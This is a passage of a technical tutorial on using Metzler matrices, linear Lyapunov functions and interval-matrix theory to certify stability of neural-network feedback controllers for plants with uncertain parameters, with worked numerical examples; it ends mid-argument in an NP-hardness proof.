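# Positive systems and Metzler matrices for certifying learned controllers of plants with interval uncertainty

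## Feedback loops, interval models and neural-network controllers

Control theory is the study of how to steer something that changes over time, such as a car, a power grid or the level of a drug in a patient's blood, by measuring its behavior and adjusting its inputs. The thing being steered is called the plant, and the device or program that steers it is called the controller. In many recent designs, the controller is a neural network trained on data rather than derived from a formula, and the model of the plant is only approximate. Proving that the plant and controller together settle down is hard in general. It is much easier for positive systems, whose state stays nonnegative whenever the starting state and the inputs are nonnegative. Concentrations, liquid levels and populations are examples of such states.

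### The plant, the loop and stability

The state of a plant is the set of variables that sums up its past for the purpose of predicting its future. Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback Systems*, a standard textbook, write a linear plant in the form

$$x' = Ax + Bu, \qquad y = Cx.$$

Here $x$ is a column vector of $n$ state variables, $x'$ is its rate of change, $u$ is the control input, and $y$ is the output that the sensors measure. The entry of $A$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is how strongly state $j$ drives state $i$. $B$ determines how the input acts on each state, and $C$ determines which combinations of states the controller receives.

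Feedback means that the controller computes $u$ from $y$. The input then changes the state, the state changes the output, and the output changes the input again. Plant and controller together form the closed loop. Because each affects the other, Åström and Murray insist on analysing the loop as a whole. Feedback can make a system insensitive to disturbances and to variation in its own parts. It can also make a plant that is stable on its own oscillate or grow without bound.

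In a linear system with one state, the sign of the coefficient of $x$ determines whether a deviation grows or shrinks, and feedback can change that sign. For example, in $x' = 2x + u$ with no control, $x(t) = e^{2t}x(0)$, so a deviation of 1 grows to about 7.4 after one unit of time. The feedback $u = -3x$ turns the equation into $x' = -x$, and the same deviation shrinks to about 0.37.

With several states, the eigenvalues of the matrix play that role. An eigenvalue is a number $\lambda$ for which some nonzero vector $v$ satisfies $Av = \lambda v$, and a plant that starts at $v$ follows $e^{\lambda t}v$. When an eigenvalue is complex, its imaginary part produces oscillation and its real part alone determines growth or decay. The system $x' = Ax$ decays to zero from every starting point exactly when all eigenvalues of $A$ have negative real part. Such a matrix is called Hurwitz.

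The system $x' = Ax$ has an equilibrium at zero, meaning that a trajectory that starts there stays there. The equilibrium is exponentially stable if there are positive constants $M$ and $\varepsilon$ such that $\|x(t)\| \le M e^{-\varepsilon t}\|x(0)\|$, so that deviations decay at least exponentially fast. If $A$ is Hurwitz, this bound holds for every initial state, but with a nonlinear controller it may hold only for initial states close enough to the equilibrium.

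Few real plants have zero as their target, but a change of coordinates puts it there. In a drug-delivery example from Åström and Murray, the two states are concentrations in two compartments of the body, the input is the injection rate into the first, and the sensor measures the second. To hold the measured concentration at $y_d$, the controller uses $u = -k(y - y_d) + u_d$, where $u_d$ is the steady injection rate that sustains $y_d$. Written in terms of the deviation $z$ from equilibrium, the constant terms drop out and the loop becomes

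$$z' = \begin{bmatrix} -k_0-k_1 & k_1 - b_0k \\ k_2 & -k_2 \end{bmatrix} z,$$

with positive rate constants $k_0, k_1, k_2$ and $b_0$. Both eigenvalues have negative real part for every gain $k > 0$.

The eigenvalues of a single, fully known matrix show whether the linear system it defines is stable. For a nonlinear loop or a whole family of matrices, the usual tool is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function of the state that is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and decreasing along every trajectory. If a linear system $\dot{x} = Ax$ is stable, one can always use $V(x) = x^\top P x$ and find the symmetric matrix $P$ by solving the linear equation $A^\top P + PA = -Q$ for a chosen positive definite $Q$ (one with $x^\top Q x > 0$ for all nonzero $x$). Anyone given $P$ can verify it without repeating the search. An object that proves a property and can be checked independently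 in this way is called a certificate.

### Plants with interval entries

The matrix $A$ comes from measurement and modelling, so its entries are never exact. *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties* (Zhang and Xu, 2023) lists measurement error, environmental disturbance and plant variability among the causes. Its examples are aircraft with uncertain aerodynamic coefficients, cars whose tyre parameters drift with wear, and robot arms with imprecisely known joint stiffness and damping. Units of the same product also vary, and a manufacturer wants one controller that works on all of them.

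It is then natural to describe each entry by a lower and an upper bound. An interval matrix is the set of all matrices whose entries lie within such bounds. Every entry takes its lowest value in the lower endpoint $A_{\text{low}}$ and its highest value in the upper endpoint $A_{\text{high}}$. A vertex is a member of the set in which each entry independently takes either its lowest or its highest value. The true plant is a fixed but unknown member of the set.

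In the one-state case this adds little trouble, because it is enough to check the largest coefficient. If the plant is $x' = ax + u$ with $a$ anywhere between 1 and 3, the feedback $u = -3x$ stabilizes it at $a = 2$ but gives $x' = 0$ at $a = 3$, so deviations never die out. The stronger feedback $u = -4x$ gives a rate between $-3$ and $-1$ and works for the whole interval.

This shortcut does not generally work for larger matrices, because raising an entry can help or hurt depending on the signs of the others. The number of vertices also grows quickly. A $3 \times 3$ matrix with all nine entries uncertain has $2^9 = 512$ vertices, and a $10 \times 10$ matrix with all entries uncertain has $2^{100}$, more than $10^{30}$. Zhang and Xu build a certificate from conditions at the vertices and then relax it to reduce the computation, since checking their condition over the full interval is NP-hard.

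### The controller as a neural network

A feedforward neural network is a chain of simple steps. Montazeri and Siami (2025), in *Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks*, use a controller $u = \Phi(y)$ with $q$ hidden layers. Call the measured output $h_0 = y$. The hidden layers then compute, one after the other,

$$h_k = \varphi(W_k h_{k-1} + b_k) \quad \text{for } k = 1, 2, \dots, q,$$

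and a last linear step turns $h_q$ into the control signal:

$$u = W_{q+1} h_q + b_{q+1}.$$

Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, adds a bias vector $b$, and applies a scalar function $\varphi$, the activation, to every component. Common activations are the hyperbolic tangent and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. Training fixes the weights and biases, after which $\Phi$ is a function with no memory. For the origin to be an equilibrium of the loop, $\Phi(0)$ must be zero. This holds if all biases are zero and the activation vanishes at zero. In other cases, shifting the coordinates to the operating point makes it hold.

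The closed loop is now $x' = Ax + B\Phi(Cx)$, which is nonlinear, so the eigenvalue test does not apply directly. Even with a single hidden neuron, the effective gain $u/y$ can vary with $y$. For $u = -3\tanh(y)$, it is close to $-3$ when $y$ is tiny but only about $-1.45$ at $y = 2$. If the plant needs a gain of $-2$ or more negative to be stable, the loop is stable near the origin but may diverge when it starts farther away.

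Engineers accept this because networks perform well. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report that neural controllers have become common in autonomous vehicles, robotic manipulation and power-system regulation. They argue that safety-critical uses need guarantees that testing alone cannot provide.

### Why simulated runs do not settle the question

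Testing a controller by simulating the loop from random starting states can be very misleading. For example, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, trained a network to drive behind another car on a single lane, choosing at each step to brake, idle or accelerate. Their first network's training rarely included hard braking by the car ahead, and it crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs when that car braked hard. They then trained a smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons each, using frequent emergency stops. This network did not crash in any of 1,000 runs from sampled starting states behind a braking car.

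Prebet and colleagues then ran a verification tool that searches the whole set of admissible states. It found 11,059 regions in which the network's chosen action broke the proven safety condition. Simulating from one representative point per region produced 4,852 crashes behind a normally driven car and 8,713 behind a braking one, so the sampled test had missed thousands of bad states. Of these cases, 181 and 40 respectively ended in a crash even under full emergency braking, which the proof rules out. They traced this discrepancy to the simulator's coarse time step.

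If 1,000 independent runs all succeed, one can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of initial states fail, weighted by the distribution from which they were sampled. That distribution may rarely produce the dangerous initial states. More samples lower the bound, but it remains statistical, even with the million independent samples used in the final test of *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026). An interval model requires sampling plants as well as initial states. Every run also stops after a finite time, while stability concerns behavior over all time.

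### Stability and safety

Stability concerns where the trajectories end up. In control, safety means that the system never crosses stated limits on the way. For the car above, the gap to the other car must never drop below one car length, however long the trip. Li and colleagues treat stability and safety as separate properties to certify. They use Lyapunov functions for stability and barrier functions, which separate the safe states from the forbidden ones, for safety.

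A stable system can still be unsafe. The system $x_1' = -x_1 + 10x_2$, $x_2' = -x_2$ is stable because both eigenvalues equal $-1$. But if it starts at $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, then $x_1 = 10te^{-t}$, which climbs to about 3.7 before it decays and so exceeds a limit of 3. A system can also be safe without being stable, as when a car keeps its distance forever but its speed never settles.

Papers in this area use these terms loosely. Montazeri and Siami speak of safety certificates, but their theorems establish exponential stability and that nonnegative states remain nonnegative. The second result is itself a safety property, though a modest one, since it bounds the states only from below.

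### What positivity buys

One general method for proving stability is the verifier that Li and colleagues describe. It computes a linear bound on a Lyapunov condition over a box of states and splits the box wherever the bound is inconclusive, processing tens of thousands of smaller boxes at once on a graphics processor. Other methods solve large optimisation problems over symmetric matrices.

Nonnegative states allow a check that needs much less computation. If every component of $x$ is nonnegative, increasing an entry of $A$ never lowers any component of $Ax$. From the same initial state, the trajectory of the plant with the largest entries therefore never falls below that of any other plant in the interval. If that trajectory goes to zero, so do all the others, because they lie between it and zero. This argument requires the states to stay nonnegative, which holds for a linear system from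 every nonnegative initial state exactly when no off-diagonal entry of $A$ is negative. Such a matrix is called a Metzler matrix.

The certificate is also smaller, because a weighted sum of the states, with one positive weight per state, can replace the matrix $P$. For 100 states, that means 100 numbers instead of the 5,050 in a symmetric matrix. Rantzer and Valcher, in *A Tutorial on Positive Systems and Large Scale Control*, stress this linear growth as the main advantage for large systems. Valcher (2021), in *Scalable Control of Positive Systems*, expresses the stability conditions as linear programs, which are optimisation problems with a linear objective and linear constraints. The same approach can include a neural network if its output can be bounded between two linear gains, so that the closed loop also has a lowest and a highest matrix.

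The positive-systems approach requires the closed loop to preserve nonnegativity, and many loops do not. A controller that corrects too strongly will drive some state below zero.

### A running example

Montazeri and Siami test their method on a plant with three states. Their model has one matrix that acts on the present state and another that acts on a delayed state. With the delay set to zero the two simply add up, and the sum has the endpoints

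$$A_{\text{low}} = \begin{bmatrix} -5 & 5 & 4 \\ 6 & -7 & 5 \\ 4 & 5 & -5 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad A_{\text{high}} = \begin{bmatrix} -4 & 6 & 5 \\ 7 & -6 & 6 \\ 5 & 6 & -4 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Each of the original matrices has entries uncertain by 0.5, so each entry of the sum has an interval of width 1. $B$ is a column of ones and $C$ is a row of ones, so the single input acts equally on all three states and the sensor measures their total, $y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3$.

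Every row of $A_{\text{low}}$ sums to 4 and every row of $A_{\text{high}}$ sums to 7, so the vector of ones is an eigenvector of both, with eigenvalues 4 and 7. Starting from $(1,1,1)$, the uncontrolled state therefore grows like $e^{4t}$ under $A_{\text{low}}$ and $e^{7t}$ under $A_{\text{high}}$. The plants in between grow at rates between these two, so no plant in the interval is stable without control.

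The constant-gain feedback $u = -3y$ subtracts 3 from every entry of the matrix. This lowers each row sum by 9, to $-5$ at the lower endpoint and $-2$ at the upper one. The off-diagonal entries all stay positive, and the smallest falls from 4 to 1.

The actual controller is a network with zero biases. Montazeri and Siami trained it on trajectories from a conventional PID controller, which reacts to the output, its integral and its derivative, with gains of $-0.9$, $-0.1$ and $-0.2$. The proportional term alone would leave every row sum positive, so the trained network responds much more strongly than that term alone. For outputs $y$ between 0 and 4.5, its control signal lies between $-3y$ and $-2.44y$. They also simulated four plants drawn from the interval, with 100 random starts each, and every trajectory decayed to zero.

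## Stability tests for positive systems by linear inequalities

In the running example, the feedback $u = -3y$ made every row sum negative and kept every off-diagonal entry positive. These two facts, which can be checked by hand, prove that the loop is stable. The proof starts from the signs of the off-diagonal entries.

### When nonnegative states stay nonnegative

Take any linear system $x' = Ax$, whether a plant alone or a closed loop. Its $i$-th state obeys

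$$x_i' = a_{ii}x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_{ij}x_j.$$

Suppose $A$ is Metzler and all states start nonnegative. A state must reach zero before it can become negative. At the first moment some $x_i$ reaches zero, the term $a_{ii}x_i$ vanishes. The remaining terms in $x_i'$ are products of nonnegative numbers, so $x_i' \ge 0$ and nothing pushes the state below zero.

This leaves a gap, because a state at zero whose derivative is also zero could still become negative. To close it, we add a small constant $\varepsilon > 0$ to every derivative and every starting value. If a state of this modified system reached zero for the first time, its derivative there would be at least $\varepsilon$. But a state that has just decreased to zero cannot have a positive derivative, so no state reaches zero. As $\varepsilon \to 0$, the modified trajectory converges to the original one, which is therefore nonnegative.

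For the converse, suppose some off-diagonal entry $a_{ij}$ is negative. If $x_j = 1$ and all other states are zero at the initial time, then $x_i' = a_{ij} < 0$ at that time, so $x_i$ immediately becomes negative. The diagonal entries can have any sign.

In matrix form, the same result is that the matrix exponential $e^{At}$ has only nonnegative entries for all $t \ge 0$ exactly when $A$ is Metzler. This follows because the solution of $x' = Ax$ is $x(t) = e^{At}x(0)$, so column $j$ of $e^{At}$ is the trajectory that starts with one unit in state $j$. *Linear positive control systems on time scales. Controllability* (2012) extends the result to other kinds of time step.

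For a system with inputs and outputs, $x' = Ax + Bu$ and $y = Cx + Du$, the definition in *Antagonistic Control* (2026) also requires $B$, $C$ and $D$ to be nonnegative. If all states start at zero and only input $k$ is on, $x'$ is initially a multiple of column $k$ of $B$, so a negative entry there drives a state below zero. Likewise, if only state $j$ is nonzero and the input is off, $y$ is a multiple of column $j$ of $C$, so a negative entry there makes an output negative.

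A controller may still send negative inputs, as $u = -3y$ does. The closed-loop matrix $A - 3BC$ must then be Metzler, and the condition on input matrices applies to the remaining inputs, such as disturbances.

### A weighted sum of the states that decays

From here on, inequalities between vectors hold entry by entry. Let $A$ be Metzler, and suppose some vector $v > 0$ satisfies $v^\top A < 0$. We call this condition the column test because entry $j$ of $v^\top A$ is a weighted sum of column $j$ of $A$. Then $V(x) = v^\top x$ is a linear Lyapunov function, meaning a sum of the states with positive weights that decreases along every nonnegative trajectory except the one that stays at zero.

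To see how fast it falls, set

$$\varepsilon = \min_j \frac{-(v^\top A)_j}{v_j} > 0.$$

Then $v^\top A \le -\varepsilon v^\top$. Multiplying both sides by a nonnegative $x$ preserves the inequality, a step that *Sign properties of Metzler matrices with applications* (2015) states as an equivalence, and so

$$V' = v^\top A x \le -\varepsilon v^\top x = -\varepsilon V.$$

Hence $V(x(t)) \le e^{-\varepsilon t}V(x(0))$. Since no state is negative, each $v_i x_i$ is at most $V$, so every state decays at least as fast as $e^{-\varepsilon t}$. An initial state with negative entries is the difference of two nonnegative ones, so by linearity its trajectory is the difference of two decaying trajectories and also decays. Therefore $A$ is Hurwitz.

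The proof uses nonnegativity twice, once to multiply by $x$ and once to bound each state by $V$. Without the Metzler property, the column test proves nothing. For example, the matrix

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & -5 \\ -5 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

passes with $v = (1,1)$, since both column sums are $-4$, but its eigenvalues are $-4$ and $6$.

Conversely, every Hurwitz Metzler matrix has such a $v$. When $A$ is Hurwitz, $e^{At}$ decays, and integrating it over all time gives

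$$\int_0^\infty e^{At}\,dt = -A^{-1}.$$

The integrand has no negative entries, so neither does $-A^{-1}$. Let $v_j$ be the sum of column $j$ of $-A^{-1}$. Each $v_j$ is positive because an invertible matrix has no zero column. Also, $v^\top A = (-1, \dots, -1)$. If state $j$ starts at one unit and the other states start at zero, $v_j$ is the sum of all states integrated over all future time.

In the running example, the feedback $u = -3y$ turns the upper endpoint into

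$$\begin{bmatrix} -7 & 3 & 2 \\ 4 & -9 & 3 \\ 2 & 3 & -7 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Its columns sum to $-1$, $-3$ and $-2$, so $v = (1,1,1)$ passes the test. The measured output $y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ is therefore a linear Lyapunov function for this plant, with $y' \le -y$.

### Other tests that give the same answer

Rantzer (2012), in *Distributed Control of Positive Systems*, collects several conditions that are each equivalent to a Metzler matrix $A$ being Hurwitz. The column test is one of them. The others are:

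- Row test: there is a vector $w > 0$ with $Aw < 0$.
- Inverse test: $-A^{-1}$ exists and has no negative entries.
- Diagonal test: there is a diagonal matrix $P$ with positive diagonal entries such that $A^\top P + PA$ is negative definite.

The row test is the column test applied to $A^\top$, which is Metzler and has the same eigenvalues as $A$. It corresponds to a different Lyapunov function, $V(x) = \max_i x_i/w_i$. If a state in the box $0 \le x \le w$ lies on the face $x_i = w_i$, the other states are at most their own limits, so $x_i' \le (Aw)_i < 0$ and the trajectory moves back into the box. The same argument applies to every scaled copy of the box, so trajectories enter smaller and smaller boxes and converge to zero.

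For the diagonal test, no separate search is necessary. Given a $v$ from the column test and a $w$ from the row test, Rantzer sets $P = \operatorname{diag}(v_1/w_1, \dots, v_n/w_n)$, so that $Pw = v$. Then

$$(A^\top P + PA)w = A^\top v + PAw < 0.$$

The matrix $A^\top P + PA$ is symmetric and Metzler, and it passes the row test, so all its eigenvalues are negative. Since it is symmetric, it is therefore negative definite. In the running example, $v$ and $w$ can both be the vector of ones, which makes $P$ the identity matrix and the sum of the squared states a quadratic Lyapunov function.

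Much of this theory was developed under the name of M-matrices before it was used in control. If $A$ is Metzler and Hurwitz, then $-A$ is a nonsingular M-matrix, which means its off-diagonal entries are at most zero and its eigenvalues have positive real part. Mathematicians and economists have collected dozens of equivalent conditions for such matrices. One of them, listed in *Graph-Theoretic Stability Conditions for Metzler Matrices and Monotone Systems* (2019), is useful for small matrices. It requires all leading principal minors of $-A$ (the determinants of its top-left blocks of size $1, 2, \dots, n$) to be positive.

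Two consequences are useful in practice. First, every diagonal entry of a Hurwitz Metzler matrix is negative, since otherwise the corresponding entry of $Aw$ would be nonnegative. A single nonnegative diagonal entry therefore rules out stability. Second, changing the speeds of individual states preserves stability. If $D$ is diagonal with positive entries, then $Aw < 0$ implies $DAw < 0$, so $DA$ is Hurwitz too. *A note on diffusive solutions of the Lyapunov and Riccati inequalities* (2026) calls this property D-stability. An engineer who knows the ratios within each row of $A$, but not how fast each state responds, can still prove stability.

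### The dominant eigenvalue and the row sums

The dominant eigenvalue, the one with the largest real part, determines stability. It may be one of a complex pair for a general matrix, but it is always real for a Metzler matrix. *Global Stabilization of a Class of Partially Known Positive Systems* derives the Metzler result from the Perron–Frobenius theorem. For any matrix with no negative entries, the theorem guarantees that the spectral radius $r$, the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues, is itself an eigenvalue and has a nonnegative eigenvector.

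To apply it, we add a multiple $sI$ of the identity to $A$, with $s$ large enough to make the diagonal nonnegative as well. All eigenvalues of $A + sI$ lie in a disc of radius $r$ around zero, and the disc's rightmost point, $r$, is itself an eigenvalue. Subtracting $sI$ moves the disc left by $s$, so the dominant eigenvalue of $A$ is the real number $\lambda = r - s$. Because $\lambda$ is real, the slowest-decaying mode of a stable positive system does not oscillate.

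Without any eigenvalue computation, $\lambda$ can be bounded between the smallest and largest row sums of $A$. For the upper bound, let $R$ be the largest row sum and let $\delta > 0$. Every row of $A - (R+\delta)I$ has a negative sum, so this matrix passes the row test with $w = (1, \dots, 1)$ and is Hurwitz. Hence $\lambda < R + \delta$. Since $\delta$ was arbitrary, $\lambda \le R$. For the lower bound, let $\rho$ be the smallest row sum. If the system starts at $(1, \dots, 1)$, every state stays at or above $e^{\rho t}$, so $\lambda \ge \rho$. Column sums give bounds in the same way, because $A^\top$ has the same eigenvalues.

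When all row sums are equal, the two bounds are equal. *Boundedness of solutions in feedback systems with antithetic controllers* (2026) uses this to build a 12-state test system. The off-diagonal entries are random nonnegative numbers, and each diagonal entry is $-1$ minus the sum of the other entries in its row. Every row then sums to $-1$, so the dominant eigenvalue is $-1$ for any choice of the random entries.

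In other cases the plain row sums may straddle zero and settle nothing. The remedy is to weight them. For any $w > 0$,

$$\min_i \frac{(Aw)_i}{w_i} \;\le\; \lambda \;\le\; \max_i \frac{(Aw)_i}{w_i},$$

which amounts to measuring each state in units of $w_i$. The row test is a search for units in which every row sum is negative.

### A two-state example by hand

Consider the Metzler matrix

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} -3 & 4 \\ 1 & -2 \end{bmatrix}.$$

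The row sums are $1$ and $-1$ and the column sums are $-2$ and $2$, so neither pair decides. For the row test, a positive $w$ must satisfy

$$-3w_1 + 4w_2 < 0, \qquad w_1 - 2w_2 < 0.$$

These inequalities put $w_2/w_1$ between $1/2$ and $3/4$. The choice $w = (3,2)$ works and gives $Aw = (-1,-1)$, so $A$ is Hurwitz.

For the column test, the inequalities are $-3v_1 + v_2 < 0$ and $4v_1 - 2v_2 < 0$, so $v_2/v_1$ must lie between 2 and 3. Choosing $v = (2,5)$ gives $v^\top A = (-1,-2)$, so the weighted sum $V = 2x_1 + 5x_2$ satisfies $V' = -x_1 - 2x_2 \le -0.4V$. The eigenvalues are about $-0.44$ and $-4.56$, so the true decay rate is about 0.44, slightly faster than the certified rate of 0.4.

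The remaining tests agree. The leading principal minors of $-A$ are $3$ and $3 \cdot 2 - 4 \cdot 1 = 2$, both positive, and

$$-A^{-1} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0.5 & 1.5 \end{bmatrix}$$

has no negative entries. For the diagonal test, $P = \operatorname{diag}(2/3,\, 5/2)$ gives a matrix $A^\top P + PA$ with $-4$ and $-10$ on the diagonal and about $5.17$ off it. Its determinant is about 13.3, so it is negative definite.

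If the entry 4 rises to 7, the row test requires $w_2/w_1$ to be above $1/2$ and below $3/7$. No such number exists, and the system is unstable. In general, a $2 \times 2$ Metzler matrix is Hurwitz exactly when both diagonal entries are negative and $a_{12}a_{21} < a_{11}a_{22}$, meaning that the product of the couplings between the two states is less than the product of their decay rates.

### How many unknowns each test has

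The standard stability certificate for general linear systems, restated in *Linear Program-Based Stability Conditions for Nonlinear Autonomous Systems* (2025), is a full quadratic Lyapunov matrix $P$. It has $n(n+1)/2$ free entries. Rantzer attributes the poor scaling of classical multivariable methods partly to this quadratic growth, which occurs even when most entries of $A$ are zero. The column and row tests each have only $n$ unknowns and $n$ inequalities, plus the requirement that the unknowns be positive.

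*Scalable Control Design for K-positive Linear Systems* (2020) describes linear growth in complexity, which holds for the number of unknowns and constraints. A general-purpose solver may still take more than linear time, and a matrix with no zeros has $n^2$ entries to read.

Checking a given $w$ takes less computation than finding one. Rantzer points out that the number of operations needed to compute $Aw$ is proportional to the number of nonzero entries of $A$. If each of 1,000 states depends on itself and four others, computing $Aw$ takes about 5,000 multiplications.

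For a single known matrix, $w$ can be found without a linear program by solving $Aw = -b$ for any vector $b > 0$. By a theorem in *Global Stabilization of a Class of Partially Known Positive Systems*, $A$ is Hurwitz exactly when this equation has a nonnegative solution. Rantzer instead simulates $w' = Aw$ from any positive start until $Aw < 0$, which happens in finite time if $A$ is Metzler and Hurwitz. In the two-state example, $w = (1,1)$ fails because $Aw = (1,-1)$, but an Euler step of size 0.2 gives $w = (1.2, 0.8)$, where $Aw = (-0.4,-0.4)$. Other matrices can take many more steps, particularly when the second-slowest mode decays almost as slowly as the slowest.

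An eigenvalue routine can also test the stability of one known matrix. Linear programs become worthwhile when something besides $w$ is unknown, such as a controller gain, or when one vector must satisfy the inequalities for many matrices, as with an interval plant.

### Checking a network one node at a time

Each row of $Aw < 0$ is a separate inequality, and row $i$ involves only those states that act directly on state $i$. Rantzer illustrates this with a transport network of four buffers, in which $x_i$ is the content of buffer $i$. Buffers 1 and 4 drain to the outside at rates 1 and 4, while buffers 2 and 3 can only pass material to other buffers. For one set of transfer rates that Rantzer computes, the matrix is

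$$A = \begin{bmatrix} -3 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 & 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 & -2 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 & -5 \end{bmatrix}.$$

For $w = (0.5,\ 0.5,\ 1.69,\ 0.87)$, every entry of $Aw$ is roughly $-1$. The operator of buffer 1 can verify the first row, $-3(0.5) + 0.5 = -1$, using local rates and one number from buffer 2, and no operator needs a model of the whole network.

Likewise, column $j$ involves only the buffers that receive material from buffer $j$. The column sums are $-1$, $0$, $0$ and $-4$, so the total content never rises, but the unweighted total fails the column test because two of the sums are zero. Slightly larger weights on the buffers without a drain, $v = (1,\ 1.2,\ 1.2,\ 1)$, make every entry negative, with $v^\top A = (-0.6,\ -0.2,\ -0.4,\ -3.8)$.

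Rantzer's other example is a formation of four vehicles that adjust their positions using measured distances to their neighbors. The states are positions, which can be negative. The stability test still applies to this linear system, because the matrix is Metzler whenever the adjustment gains are nonnegative, and whether it is Hurwitz depends only on the matrix. The sign of the states does matter for a nonlinear controller whose bounds hold only at nonnegative outputs.

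Local checks suit large control systems because, as Rantzer and Valcher observe, the feedback matrices in these systems are typically sparse, and practical requirements fix the pattern of zeros in advance. The diagonal test can also be split into local checks. Rantzer proves that a symmetric Metzler matrix with $m$ nonzero entries above the diagonal is negative semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of $m$ negative semidefinite matrices with only four nonzero entries each. One large matrix inequality can therefore be replaced by a set of $2 \times 2$ inequalities, one per connection.

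The row test can also hold after the network is simplified. *Interface-Preserving H∞ Model Reduction of Network Systems* (2026) merges groups of nodes into single nodes and shows that the smaller matrix is again Metzler and Hurwitz if $w$ is constant within each group. In the transport network, buffers 1 and 2 both have $w_i = 0.5$, so merging them preserves the certificate. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so if $w$ differs within a group, the smaller matrix may or may not have these properties.

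### Discrete time and sampled models

Many models advance in discrete steps, $x(k+1) = Fx(k)$. If the system starts with one unit in state $j$ and zero in the others, its state after one step is column $j$ of $F$. The system therefore keeps nonnegative states nonnegative exactly when every entry of $F$ is nonnegative, including the diagonal. It decays to zero from every initial state exactly when the spectral radius of $F$ is below 1.

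The same tests apply with $F - I$ in place of $A$. Rantzer shows that, for a nonnegative $F$, each of these conditions is equivalent to a spectral radius below 1: some $v > 0$ satisfies $v^\top F < v^\top$, some $w > 0$ satisfies $Fw < w$, $I - F$ has a nonnegative inverse, and some positive diagonal $P$ makes $F^\top PF - P$ negative definite. The column condition $v^\top F < v^\top$ implies stability because each step multiplies $v^\top x$ by at most $\rho = \max_j (v^\top F)_j/v_j$, which is less than 1.

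A model obtained by sampling a continuous system must be checked separately for positivity. Exact sampling of $x' = Ax$ at intervals $h$ gives $F = e^{hA}$, which is nonnegative for every $h$ when $A$ is Metzler, as *Stability under dwell time constraints* (2024) notes. The common Euler approximation $F = I + hA$ can lose this property, because its diagonal entries $1 + ha_{ii}$ turn negative when $h$ is too large. *Stability and stabilization of linear positive systems on time scales* (2019) proves that the Euler model of a stable positive system is stable if it is still positive. For the two-state matrix above, positivity requires $h \le 1/3$. At $h = 0.4$ the Euler model is stable but not positive, and at $h = 0.5$ it is unstable.

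The reverse inference fails too. A nonnegative sampled model does not imply that the state stays nonnegative between samples. Take

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & -2\pi \\ 2\pi & -1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The state spirals around zero once per unit of time and takes negative values, but sampling it with $h = 1$ gives $F = e^{-1}I$, which has no negative entry.

A controller that runs on a computer introduces a further difficulty, because it typically updates $u$ only at the sampling instants and holds it constant in between. With continuous feedback $u = -3x$, the state of the one-state plant $x' = 2x + u$ never changes sign. If the controller instead holds each value of $u$ for a time $h$, the state at the next sample is

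$$x(k+1) = \left(1.5 - 0.5e^{2h}\right)x(k).$$

The factor becomes negative once $h$ exceeds about 0.55, so the state overshoots zero. Beyond about 0.80 the factor is below $-1$, and the loop diverges.

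## Why one endpoint decides the stability of a Metzler interval

The column and row tests apply to one known matrix, but the matrix of an interval plant can be any member of a set. If every member is Metzler, testing the upper endpoint alone determines whether they are all stable. General intervals have no comparable shortcut.

### Endpoints and vertices can mislead

Consider the interval with endpoints

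$$A_{\text{low}} = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ -1 & -3 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad A_{\text{high}} = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ -1 & -1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

A $2 \times 2$ matrix is Hurwitz exactly when its trace is negative and its determinant is positive. Both endpoints have negative trace and determinant 1, so both are Hurwitz. But the interval also contains

$$\begin{bmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ -1 & -1 \end{bmatrix},$$

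whose determinant is $-1$ and whose larger eigenvalue is $\sqrt{2} - 1 \approx 0.41$.

Only the second column varies, and the determinant is $a_{12} - a_{22}$. Both entries rise by 2 from one endpoint to the other, so the determinant stays at 1. The unstable matrix combines the lowest $a_{12}$ with the highest $a_{22}$. Every matrix on the straight line between the endpoints is Hurwitz, so sampling along that line would not find the unstable matrix.

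The unstable matrix is a vertex, and checking all four vertices would have found it. Białas once claimed that this always works. Rohn (1996), in *Checking Properties of Interval Matrices*, recounts how two groups, Karl, Greschak and Verghese, and Barmish and Hollot, refuted the claim. One uncertain entry is enough for a counterexample. Let $r$ lie between 1 and 5 in

$$\begin{bmatrix} -r & 4 & 7 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & -10 & -1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

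The eigenvalues are the roots of $s^3 + (r+1)s^2 + (r+3)s + (10r-4)$. All coefficients are positive, so by the Routh test the matrix is Hurwitz exactly when $(r+1)(r+3) > 10r - 4$, or $r^2 - 6r + 7 > 0$. This quadratic is $2$ at $r = 1$ and at $r = 5$, so both vertices are stable, but it is $-2$ at $r = 3$, so the midpoint is unstable.

Kharitonov proved in 1978 that if each coefficient of a polynomial varies within its own interval, all the resulting polynomials are stable when four particular ones are. The survey by Blondel and Tsitsiklis (2000) reports that interval matrices have no analogous theorem. Even checking every edge, where one entry varies and the others stay at their extremes, does not prove that all the matrices in the interval are stable.

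### Deciding stability is NP-hard

The number of vertices, up to $2^{n^2}$, does not by itself prove the problem hard, since a cleverer test might not need to check them all. The evidence for hardness comes from complexity theory, which calls a problem NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems that have no known fast algorithm. An algorithm is "fast" in this sense if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the input.

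Nemirovskii (1993), in *Several NP-Hard Problems Arising in Robust Stability Analysis*, proved that deciding several properties of interval matrices, including stability, is NP-hard. Poljak and Rohn had independently shown that deciding whether every matrix in an interval is invertible is NP-hard. According to Blondel and Tsitsiklis, deciding stability remains NP-hard when only some entries of one row and one column vary, each between $-1$ and $1$.

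Rohn proves hardness even when every entry has the same tolerance of $\pm 1$. In condensed form, the argument starts with an interval centered at $-P$, where $P$ is symmetric and positive definite. Let $z$ be a vector whose entries are each $1$ or $-1$. Then $-P + zz^\top$ is a member of the interval. For any vector $x$ and any member $M$,

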